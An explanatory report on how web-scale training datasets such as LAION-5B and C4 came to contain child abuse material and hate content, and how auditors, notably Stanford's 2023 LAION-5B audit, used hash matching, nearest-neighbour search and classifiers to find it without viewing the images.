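# Audits that found child abuse material and hate content in web-scale AI training datasets

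## How web-scale datasets are built and how unwanted material gets in

A web-scale dataset is a collection of hundreds of millions to billions of texts or captioned images that software gathers from the web for training AI models. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. Google trained its language model T5 on C4, a body of English web text. Nobody looks through such a collection before training starts, because it is too large. Looking at each image in LAION-5B for one second would take one person about 185 years without sleep.

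Since 2021, outside researchers have published audits of a few web-scale datasets. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported pornography, images of sexual violence and racist slurs in LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of images in LAION-5B that child-protection organisations had already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). All of this got in through ordinary engineering decisions, most of them reasonable for engineers who wanted a great many images with matching captions.

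### From a web page into LAION-5B

LAION-5B and C4 were both built from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) puts a typical snapshot at around 3 billion pages. LAION, a nonprofit research organisation whose contributors worked unpaid, used the archive to build an open counterpart to the private collection of 400 million captioned images on which OpenAI trained CLIP, a model it released in 2021.

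LAION's software extracted every image link that had alt-text from Common Crawl's metadata files and used the alt-text as the caption. One sample image in the LAION-5B paper, for example, shows a chair with the caption "Green Apple Chair". Alt-text is the description a site owner gives an image so that screen-reader software can read it aloud to blind visitors. Much alt-text is poor, and many images have none. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which even reputable, busy sites supplied it for only about half of their images, and other work suggesting that some owners fill it with keywords to raise their search rankings.

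The metadata files hold links, so LAION had to download the images itself. About 300 cheap rented machines worked in parallel, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The software removed captions under five characters, files under 5 kilobytes, oversized images and duplicates. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, calls the remaining pairs the "raw dataset". LAION-5B had about 50 billion pairs at this stage.

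The next step removed nine-tenths of them. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, an embedding, and turns a piece of text into another list of the same length. OpenAI had trained it so that an image and its own caption end up with similar lists. LAION compared the two by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the image's list and v is the caption's. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For LAION-400M, the team dropped every pair below 0.3. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, explains that the team tried several thresholds and had people judge how well the remaining captions fit their images, and that 0.28 and 0.29 had often looked fine too. For LAION-5B, the threshold was lowered to 0.28 for English pairs (LAION-2B-en) and 0.26 for all others. Just under 6 billion pairs met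 these thresholds, including the chair example.

LAION used the same CLIP embeddings in a further step to remove illegal content. In the 2021 version, software compared each image with a list of category words, some of them sexual, and flagged the image if a sexual category was among its two closest matches. It then discarded a flagged image if the caption contained words about children or if the image's embedding was close to such words. Schuhmann reported that this removed many harmless pictures, which the team accepted because it had a vast supply of new ones. Missing an illegal image is the more serious error. When the team checked 3,456 samples by hand, it found twelve sexually explicit images, of which the software had flagged four. Twelve is too few for a reliable rate, but an explicit image that wasn't flagged would never have been checked for links to children. Beaumont (2022), in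 *LAION-5B*, said only that the team had filtered illegal content out of the LAION-5B dataset "to the possible extent".

The team kept explicit images that it took to be legal. LAION tagged them with an unsafe score (p_unsafe), which estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an image is sexually explicit. A small classifier computes the score from a CLIP embedding, and it was right 96 per cent of the time on a balanced, hand-labelled test set of 3,000 images. At a threshold of 0.5, Beaumont counted 2.9 per cent of the English images as unsafe, or about 67 million. Schuhmann and colleagues kept them to encourage research on dataset curation, and left each user to decide what to exclude. The score measures only explicitness, so a lawful picture of adults and a criminal picture of a child can both score 0.99.

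For each image, LAION published one row in a table, with an identifier, the link, the caption, the width and height, and scores for image-text similarity, unsafe content and watermarks, but not the picture itself. After the Stanford findings, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web". This is true, but users have to download the pictures before they can train a model on them, which they can do in a week with LAION's own download tool and ten machines. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions.

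Because users download the images separately, their copies differ. Links go dead when site owners delete pictures or whole sites close. The datasheet in the appendix to *LAION-5B*, a questionnaire the builders filled in about their dataset, offers no guarantee that any linked image still exists and no archive of the original images. A copy from spring 2022 therefore holds pictures that a copy from 2024 lacks. The later copy can also contain new images if somebody has put them behind old links. LAION (2024) explains that it computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of every image in early 2023 to guard against such replacements.

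The datasheet presents the link format as good for privacy, since a picture drops out of LAION-5B automatically when its host deletes it. But Birhane and colleagues had already pointed out that the picture may still be on the servers of everyone who downloaded it earlier. Auditors can no longer check a picture once its link is dead, although some model may have trained on it in 2022. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that no central authority hosts the actual data in an open dataset, so correcting the list does not change existing copies either.

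### What a caption filter measures

The CLIP comparison removed far more image-text pairs than any other step, but it measures only how well a caption matches its image. The more plainly a caption describes an abuse image, the more likely the pair should be to pass, while a harmless holiday photo with a file name for a caption is likely to be removed.

CLIP's measure of how well a caption fits an image is also biased. Birhane and colleagues scored a portrait of the American astronaut Eileen Collins against two captions. One describing her as an astronaut got 0.28, while one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit got 0.31. LAION-400M's cutoff of 0.3 would remove the fair caption and keep the demeaning one. For an official portrait of Barack Obama, a plain description scored below 0.3 and a conspiracy theory about his birthplace scored above it. Two hand-picked portraits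 cannot show how often this happens across 400 million pairs, and Birhane and colleagues present them as corner cases to show how little effort it took to produce them. LAION-5B's lower cutoff would not have solved the problem, since it lets through more captions of both kinds.

LAION could have removed explicit images instead of tagging and keeping them, despite the size of its datasets. *Who's in and who's out?* describes how the builders of DataComp, another large image-text collection, ran toxicity classifiers over their candidates and discarded the images and texts that were flagged. LAION had a research argument for keeping the images, and it recommended LAION-5B for academic use only. But anyone could access the files, and commercial developers used them.

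### From a web page into C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, holds the text itself, so the route is shorter. Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built it for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), starting from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, which supplies a text-only version of each page. Most of that text is not prose at all: menus, error messages, the same boilerplate over and over. Suppose that one of the pages is a recipe on a cooking blog. It has to get past these filters, which the paper lists in this order:

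1. Only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark stay. The blog's menu and buttons disappear.
2. A page with fewer than five sentences goes, and so does any line with fewer than three words.
3. A page that contains any word on a blocklist of "dirty" and "obscene" words goes entirely.
4. Lines containing the word "Javascript" go, because they are mostly warnings to switch it on.
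5. A page with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text goes.
6. A page with a curly bracket goes, since the bracket usually means program code.
7. Where the same three-sentence passage occurs more than once in the dataset, one copy stays.
8. A language detector has to rate the page as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

The filters left about 750 gigabytes of text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4 kept 365 million of the 1.1 billion pages in the snapshot that the language detector accepted as English. Without the blocklist it would have kept 395 million. The 30 million pages that the blocklist removed were longer than average and held about a fifth of the text that had passed the other filters.

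The blocklist is also the only one of the eight filters that directly targets offensive content. Its compilers wanted to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. When applied to whole pages, it removes a clinic's sexual health advice along with pornography, and it disproportionately removes text by and about minorities. It doesn't catch a hateful essay that avoids the listed words. None of the eight filters checks whether a text is lawful or whether its author meant it to be public.

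### Four kinds of unwanted content

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Most countries make it a crime merely to possess it, so unlike anything else in these datasets, even a single file is a legal problem for whoever holds it. Auditors distinguish known CSAM, which a child-protection organisation has already verified and fingerprinted, from material that nobody has yet catalogued.

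Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual or nude pictures made or published without the consent of the person shown, including hidden-camera pictures, leaked private photos and fakes. Many countries now punish publishing it, but fewer punish possessing it. Neither the pixels nor the caption shows whether the person consented, so filters that check only those cannot detect a lack of consent. The LAION-5B datasheet states the assumption that "any data found was intended to be shared freely", which is false by definition for non-consensual imagery and irrelevant for CSAM.

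Pornography, meaning explicit material that consenting adults made for an audience, is legal for adults in much of the world and banned in some countries. The dispute is about whether it should be in datasets more than whether it is legal. LAION argues for keeping it on research grounds. Birhane and colleagues respond that many of the explicit images of women come from an industry with a record of coercion, and that a model trained on them learns to associate ordinary words for women with sex.

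Hate speech has no agreed definition, but it can be described as language that attacks or demeans people for their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or a similar trait. Germany prosecutes incitement to hatred, while the United States Constitution protects most speech of this kind. Dodge and colleagues explain that even a fixed legal rule would not be enough for software to identify hate speech, because a reclaimed slur is less offensive from a member of the group it targets than from an outsider, and innuendo can demean people without using any word on a blocklist. Any percentage of hate speech reported for a dataset therefore depends on the classifier and its threshold.

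### Audits and a maintainer's own documentation

In a dataset audit, people who did not build the dataset examine its contents using a method they choose and publish, and they usually report a count of what they found. A maintainer's documentation covers different questions. In the LAION-5B datasheet, LAION answers 59 of them, including who paid for the dataset, how it was collected and what it is for. LAION acknowledges there that the data is known to contain "sexually explicit, racist, abusive" material, but gives no figures. Builders can document only what they know. LAION believed that it had filtered for abuse images, and an outsider found the ones that had slipped through.

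Documentation and outside audits can overlap. Dodge and colleagues had no part in building C4, but they call their work documentation. They propose that documentation should cover where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. The removed text is easy to overlook, and outsiders can study it only by rebuilding the dataset without the filters.

Auditing a dataset requires access to it. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, released a search index and a web demo along with the links, and Birhane and colleagues began their audit by typing ordinary words into that demo. C4 was less open because its makers published scripts for recreating it rather than the dataset. The scripts cost thousands of dollars to run, so Dodge and colleagues ran them and hosted copies for everyone else.

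Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models. OpenAI never released the images behind CLIP, and according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most attempts to reproduce the model still rely on open collections, most commonly LAION's. With a closed system, an outsider can only send inputs and study the outputs, which Schuhmann and colleagues thought made proper investigation very hard or impossible. Developers of downloadable models often withhold their data too. LAION lists Llama, Mistral and Gemma among the models whose developers do not disclose the data or how they assembled it. LAION's name comes up so often in the audit literature largely because it published its list. Only the owners of private collections can check whether those collections contain less of the same material.

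## How auditors find illegal images without viewing them

Auditors who suspect that a dataset contains CSAM can't check by looking at the images. Most institutions in the United States have no legal right to view such images, even to verify them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and every viewing harms the child in the picture again. Auditors instead use software that computes fingerprints and scores from the images. If a person needs to check an image, the auditors send its link to an organisation that can legally view it.

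The main organisations that compile hash lists of child abuse images are the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. NCMEC also runs the CyberTipline, the American hub for reports of child exploitation. Analysts at these organisations review reported images and add the hashes of those that show abuse to a list. Software elsewhere can then recognise the images without anyone viewing them again. For the LAION-5B audit, Thiel combined matching against such lists with nearest-neighbour search and machine-learning classifiers, both of which can find images missing from the lists.

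### Cryptographic hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, defines hash matching as comparing a file's hash with others stored in a database. NCMEC's lists include two kinds of cryptographic hash, MD5 and SHA-1, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of what technology companies disclose about child exploitation on their services.

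Cryptographers designed these functions so that even the smallest change to a file produces an unrelated string. The MD5 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" is 9e107d9d372bb6826bd81d3542a419d6. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes the hash to e4d909c290d0fb1ca068ffaddf22cbd0.

A matching MD5 hash is very strong evidence that two files are identical. If an auditor compared all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B with a list of ten million MD5 hashes, the chance of even one accidental match would be far below one in a billion billion. The comparison also takes little computation and doesn't require the images themselves. LAION's metadata already contained hashes of the images, and NCMEC gave the Stanford team access to its own list, so the team only had to look for hashes that appeared in both. This works even when the link to an image is dead.

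An exact hash misses every altered copy of an image. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and so does saving the picture again at a slightly lower quality, which many websites do automatically to every upload. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's hashing software, notes that abuse images typically pick up light changes as people share them, some of them invisible to the eye. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the method was "not the most desirable", and that his team used it because the hashes were already available.

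### Perceptual hashes and PhotoDNA

A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. In one of the simplest schemes, software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey pixels, then writes a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, giving a string of 64 digits. Recompressing the picture barely changes the tiny grey version, so most of the digits stay the same.

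To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions in which they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 are at distance 2. The 64-digit hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their positions, while those of a picture and its recompressed copy may differ in two or three. Somebody has to choose the distance below which two pictures count as the same. If it is too low, the software misses altered copies, and if it is too high, the software flags innocent pictures.

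The size of the dataset makes this choice harder. If the hash digits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin flips, a threshold of 10 would falsely match a picture to a given listed image about once in 100 million comparisons. In a collection as large as LAION-5B, that would mean about 58 false matches for every image on the list. The true number would be higher because real pictures are less random than coin flips (many have a bright sky at the top). Practical systems therefore use longer hashes. PDQ, which Meta offers for free, has 256 digits.

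The most widely used perceptual hash for CSAM is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft began developing in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated content analysis, the software first converts the picture to greyscale and resizes it to 400 by 400 pixels. It then divides the picture into squares and measures the shading in them. Microsoft keeps the details secret to stop offenders from evading the system, but according to the review, this also prevents independent checks.

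Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, found that PhotoDNA copes well with lossy compression, which defeats an exact hash, but much less well with cropping. This is expected of a grid-based method, because trimming an edge moves every part of the picture into a different square. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* reports that researchers have reverse-engineered PhotoDNA and that its hashes hold enough information to rebuild very small thumbnails. This contradicts Microsoft's assurances and is a good reason not to publish a list of PhotoDNA hashes.

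People can also alter a picture on purpose so that its hash no longer matches. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) calls current perceptual hashes widely vulnerable to such attacks, but reports no known real attack in over a decade of use. Ordinary cropping is probably a bigger problem for dataset audits, since the people who posted these pictures online were not trying to fool auditors of training data.

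The Stanford team used PhotoDNA without downloading any images by sending image links to Microsoft's service. The service fetched each picture, computed its hash, compared it with the hashes of known CSAM and reported whether there was a match. This method can't detect CSAM if the link is dead or the picture is not already on a list. The team already used the same service to check all the social media material it collected for other research.

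The service also limited speed. Thiel told Hendrix that it accepted about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking a few hundred thousand links takes about a day, while checking all 5.85 billion would take 37 years.

### Classifiers for material that nobody has catalogued

Hash matching cannot find a new image, however good the hash is. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety software, names sextortion and image generators among the sources of new abuse material. Old material can also be missing from the lists of known hashes if nobody has reported it.

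For such images, auditors need a classifier, a model that estimates from the picture itself how likely it is to be CSAM. The company Hive built one with the American child-safety nonprofit Thorn. According to Hive's documentation, *CSAM Detection*, the software turns the picture into an embedding and deletes the original. From the embedding alone, it computes two scores between 0 and 1, one for CSAM and one for everything else, which add up to 1. Google's Content Safety API instead gives each picture a priority for human review, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

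Training such a model is difficult because most developers cannot legally possess the examples it would learn from. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* describes a workaround that combines separate classifiers trained on legal material, such as one for sexual activity and one for age. Alternatively, developers can work with an organisation that lawfully holds real cases. Few companies have tried either approach. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, and Thorn's and Google's products make up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms say they use.

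An auditor can't rely on an ordinary nudity filter to identify CSAM because, like LAION's unsafe score, it measures only explicitness. The filter's provider may also forbid this use. OpenAI, for example, tells developers never to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model.

A classifier can wrongly flag a family's beach photo or an adult who looks young, which an exact hash match practically never does. A moderator on a social network can review the flagged pictures, but a dataset of billions of images can produce far too many to review.

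### Why a good classifier fails on the whole dataset

Suppose that LAION-5B contains 2,000 CSAM images among its 5.85 billion. Suppose also that an auditor has an excellent classifier, which catches 99 per cent of CSAM and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent pictures. It catches 1,980 of the 2,000 abuse images. It also flags 0.1 per cent of everything else, which is about 5.85 million innocent pictures. The share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

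1,980 / (1,980 + 5,850,000) ≈ 0.00034

or about 1 in 3,000. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each flagged picture would need about eight working years to get through them, nearly all of it spent on harmless images.

The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of CSAM among the pictures searched, which is about 1 in 3 million in this example. The same classifier would have a precision of 99.9 per cent on a test set in which half the pictures were CSAM. Even if its false-positive rate fell tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, it would still flag 585,000 innocent pictures.

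Auditors can do much more by raising the base rate. Suppose they first pick out 100,000 pictures that contain half of the abuse images, and then run the same classifier on this pool:

| | Whole dataset | Narrowed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures searched | 5.85 billion | 100,000 |
| CSAM among them | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| CSAM flagged | 1,980 | 990 |
| Innocent pictures flagged | about 5.85 million | 99 |
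| Share of flags that are right | about 1 in 3,000 | about 10 in 11 |

The figures in the last column are somewhat too optimistic. A pool of suspicious pictures is mostly explicit images of adults, which a classifier mistakes for CSAM more often than it does photographs of everyday objects. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, half of its flags would be wrong. An analyst could still check all 1,980 flagged pictures in a working day.

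Narrowing the search to a pool leaves out 1,000 abuse images (second row), and no later step can find them. This kind of audit therefore gives only a minimum count. Scaling its result up to the whole dataset would be a mistake, because the auditor chose the pool for being unlike the rest of the data.

### From confirmed matches to new candidates

The Stanford team narrowed the search using the unsafe scores LAION had already computed for its pictures. It sent PhotoDNA the links to the highest-scoring ones. The score was good enough for deciding where to look first, since much CSAM is explicit.

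When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team sent the link to C3P, whose analysts could open it. Thiel told Hendrix that the analysts could reach one of three conclusions. The match might be wrong, because perceptual hashes occasionally match a different image. The picture might show abuse, in which case C3P also recorded the type. Or the analysts might be unable to tell whether the person was a child. A hash match alone would not have revealed these doubtful cases. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* also warns that users of a hash database have to trust its contents, which are hard for outsiders to check.

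The team needed this check before it could take the next step, nearest-neighbour search, which starts from one picture and finds those with the closest embeddings. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the formula LAION had used to compare captions with images. The software multiplies two embeddings number by number, adds up the results to get the dot product, and divides that by the product of their lengths as vectors. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. For example, the confirmed image might be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and two other pictures might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity equals the dot product. The first of the other pictures scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.36. The search ranks the pictures by this score and returns the top k, a number the auditor chooses,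 which is why its full name is k-nearest neighbours.

Pictures with similar subjects have similar embeddings, even when their perceptual hashes are very different. Two photographs of the same kitchen taken from opposite corners have very different grids of light and dark but similar embeddings. Thiel compared the method to a reverse image search that works by theme. His team used embeddings that came with the dataset, so it didn't need the pictures for this step either.

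The search produces only a list of candidates. A high similarity to an abuse image doesn't make a picture illegal, and many of the nearest neighbours may be lawful pornography. A false match among the starting images also leads to more false results. In Thiel's example, if PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a photo of a toaster and nobody had noticed, the search would have returned many kitchen appliances. The team therefore had C3P remove false matches before searching.

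The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, including pictures that had not ranked near the top by unsafe score. The team ran them all through PhotoDNA. For pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, the team ran Thorn's classifier in a temporary cloud environment and sent the highest-scoring links to C3P. By then the pool was small and had a much higher base rate of abuse material, so the classifier's flags were worth human review.

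The method starts from catalogued images and looks for similar ones, so every step can still miss a kind of abuse that is absent from the hash lists and looks unlike anything on them. The lists also differ between organisations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned* reported that LAION later worked with both IWF and C3P to clean its dataset.

NCMEC received reports of the matches, and C3P confirmed them "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. Some matches could not be confirmed, for instance because the image was no longer available when an analyst tried to open it. An audit therefore has to count hash matches, classifier flags and images confirmed by a person separately.

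### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

When Thiel did his audit, no maker of a CSAM classifier had published a model card, a standard document describing how a model was built and how well it works. OpenAI (2026) published the first on 16 November 2026, together with a new image classifier.

The company offers the classifier free, but only to organisations that apply and are approved. ROOST says applicants must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. Smaller organisations can do both with Coop, ROOST's free review software, which supported the classifier from launch. A university group that wanted to use the classifier on a dataset would presumably need a similar arrangement.

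NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate OpenAI's CSAM classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the partnership gave OpenAI access to data from past cases under controlled conditions, which solves the problem of obtaining training examples lawfully. The classifier also separately flags suspected CSAM that may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available classifier to do so.

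OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on labelled pictures kept out of training, and online, on pictures uploaded by users. The offline results include the share of abuse images the classifier caught, broken down by the estimated age, race and sex of the children. In its model card, OpenAI warns that precision on such a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. One obvious reason is that abuse images make up a different share of the pictures in each.

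For the online test, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool and estimated that the new one would flag 48 per cent fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which agrees with the company's own "about twice". The share of the new tool's flags that are right still depends on the old tool's share. If 5 per cent of the old tool's flags were right, nearly 10 per cent of the new one's would be, and if 40 per cent were right, the new figure would be 77 per cent.

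Newsroom America lists absolute figures from three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as CSAM that nobody had catalogued before. This measures precision, but only for those flags. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That is a weaker measure, since a company can have reasons for not banning someone, or for banning someone whose picture was not CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this figure doesn't measure how often its flags are wrong.

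None of these figures would apply to a dataset like LAION-5B. Some people use image generators and upload forms to make or share abuse material, so such material is probably far more common there than in a crawl of the whole web, where most pictures show things like products and landscapes. An auditor would still have to narrow down the set of images first.

The most troubling result is that the classifier flagged only about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the test. If the test set is realistic, an audit that relied on the classifier would miss about 39 per cent of the abuse images of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues add that American racial categories are a poor measure of what people look like, so the figures do not show whether skin tone, the training data or something else causes the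 gap.

They also doubt that OpenAI's classifier is unusual in this. For years, other researchers have found similar disparities in text moderation and image filtering, and the makers of competing classifiers publish no comparable figures. Nobody outside those companies can say whether Thorn's classifier, which the Stanford team used, has the same weakness. A classifier trained on different cases, such as those in Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, might well perform differently.

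OpenAI acknowledges further limits in the model card. According to ROOST, the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The company also calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which would let outsiders compare CSAM detection tools on the same material. ROOST has started research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of these tools.

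## The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

From September to December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for child abuse images. He had earlier worked on security at Facebook and Instagram. The Observatory and Thorn had already studied how people use image generators to make CSAM. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had until then thought the generators produced it by combining what they had learned from two kinds of legal images, adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. Thiel wanted to measure how much real abuse images had also contributed to the training.

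### A tip without a match

The tip came from the AI researcher Alex Champandard. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), he had found a LAION-5B entry on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, and its Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation material. Thiel told Hendrix that the person who approached him had tried and failed to get someone to act. When Champandard tweeted about the matter, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and that "none has been found".

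That was weak evidence that the dataset was clean. Thiel told Hendrix that people who worked with LAION-5B had shared anecdotes about disturbing pictures and captions for some time, but nobody had measured anything. They had no legal right to search for abuse images, and anyone who came across one would have had to report it.

Thiel's team could search for known abuse images because it already used Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. It submitted the sample of suspicious links from the tip and found no matches. This result was inconclusive because the links may have been dead or the pictures missing from the hash lists. A caption can also describe something that its picture doesn't show.

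The team then drew its own samples from the entries that seemed most likely to contain CSAM, choosing some by words in the captions and others by LAION's unsafe score. Enough of these matched for the team to refine the method, and it started the search with the entries that had the highest unsafe scores.

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the Stanford team examined more than 32 million data points, about half a per cent of LAION-5B. Checking that many links at PhotoDNA's default speed would take 74 days of continuous processing. Thiel told Hendrix that the team was working with hundreds of thousands of images, so it probably checked most of the 32 million only through LAION's metadata. Either way, the team left more than 99 per cent of the dataset unexamined. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) concluded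 that the dataset almost certainly contained more abuse material.

### One pass through part of the dataset

LAION published the dataset in three parts: 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 other languages (called LAION-2B-multi), and 1.27 billion pairs whose language the software could not identify. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives Thiel's numbers for the first segment of LAION-2B-multi.

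PhotoDNA found 27 matches in this segment, and the team sent the links to C3P for checking. The team then ran a nearest-neighbour search from each of the 27 to find images with similar embeddings. The searches returned 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those to known CSAM.

About 1 in 22 of the live neighbours of confirmed images was a known abuse image. The audit's eventual total of 3,226 suspected entries is about 1 in 1.8 million of the whole dataset. Even if the true total were five times as high, a neighbour of a confirmed image would still be about 16,000 times as likely to match as an entry picked at random. The search also raised the number of matches from 27 to 115, so the team would have found less than a quarter of them using the unsafe scores alone.

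The 88 matches were copies of only 43 different pictures, some of which appeared as many as eight times. The team could tell because PhotoDNA returns an identifier for the known image behind each match, and two copies of a picture share it even if one is smaller or more compressed. The copies were in the dataset because LAION's software, as Schuhmann described in 2021, treated an entry as a duplicate only if both its link and its caption matched those of an earlier entry. A picture that ten websites had posted could therefore enter the dataset ten times.

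Repeated images further harm the children pictured, because a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data. 404 Media quotes Thiel's concern about the "reinforcement of images of specific victims".

PhotoDNA could not check the 819 neighbours whose links were dead. If they had matched as often as the live ones, they would have added about 37 abuse images. The 1,866 live neighbours without a match could still have been illegal, so the team also used Thorn's classifier.

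### What each total counts

Thiel's team found 3,226 entries of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, or 31 per cent.

The larger number counts rows in LAION's table, so a picture that appears eight times counts eight times. Blaze Media's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset* quotes the report's wording, "dataset entries of suspected CSAM". Many newspapers reported these entries as 3,200 images, which overstates the number of different pictures, probably by a lot if the first segment of LAION-2B-multi is typical.

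Nobody had ruled out abuse material in the other 2,218 entries. The Stanford Internet Observatory acknowledges that C3P could not confirm every match. Some people's ages were unclear, and for a match with NCMEC's exact hashes, there may have been no live image to check. "Suspected" therefore covers evidence of very different strength, from an exact match with NCMEC's list, which is close to certain, to a flag from Thorn's classifier, which is only a reason to check the image.

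Sources differ on what the figure of 1,008 counts. The Register says it counts images, "some included multiple times", so there were fewer than 1,008 different pictures. LAION says it counts links that still worked in December 2023 and led to "CSAM" or "likely CSAM", and adds that no third party has checked the figure since.

News reports also gave other figures. David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, published in The Verge, reported "at least 1,679 illegal images". This may be the number of different pictures, a subtotal for one method or a figure from an early draft. 404 Media, which received the report before publication, gives 3,226 and 1,008 in its opening sentence but later mentions "at least 2,000" entries that third parties had confirmed. The later figure contradicts the opening sentence and may also come from a draft.

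| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 | Thiel's report | Rows in LAION-5B with suspected CSAM, repeats included |
| 1,008 | Thiel's report | Those that outside organisations validated |
| "many hundreds" | Thiel's abstract | Instances of known CSAM only |
| at least 1,679 | David | Unclear |
| at least 2,000 | 404 Media | Suspected entries, perhaps from a draft |

The report's text also changed after publication on 20 December 2023. Stanford's library record lists seven modifications: three on 21 December, one each on 22, 23 and 26 December, and one on 23 April 2024. Press stories from the week of publication may therefore rely on different versions of the report.

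### What the count leaves out

The report calls its count "inherently a significant undercount", according to 404 Media, and gives these reasons: the hash lists are incomplete, many links no longer worked, the team could not access the images as LAION originally downloaded them, and the unsafe score is not very accurate.

The team could measure only one of these gaps, the dead links. Thiel told Hendrix that about 30 per cent of all the links it checked were offline, which agrees with the 819 out of 2,773 in the pass above. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as the rest, the original number would be 1/0.7 = 1.43 times the number still online, or 43 per cent more. Thiel put it at 30 to 50 per cent. He also expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures, because hosts have more reason to delete them. If half of them had gone, the original number would be twice the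 number still online. This correction applies only to matches that needed a working link. NCMEC's hashes could match an entry whether or not the picture was still online.

When Hendrix asked how much larger the problem might be, Thiel said his "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found. He didn't say whether he was multiplying the validated entries, which would give a range of about 2,000 to 5,000, or all the suspected ones, which would give about 6,500 to 16,000. In the same answer, he said the problem was "not massively bigger" than what the team had detected. He offered no calculation, so his estimate is an informed guess rather than a result of the audit like the count of 1,008 validated entries.

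The report's most widely quoted sentence says that having a copy of LAION-5B "populated even in late 2023" implies possessing thousands of illegal images. The validated count was about one thousand. Dead links can't make up the difference, because a copy from late 2023 would lack any picture whose link had already died. "Thousands" is an inference, which could still be right if most of the suspected entries were both illegal and online, or if the dataset contained a lot of uncatalogued material. LAION later objected to claims of "many thousands" based on its own search with other hash lists, though such lists can't reveal uncatalogued images either.

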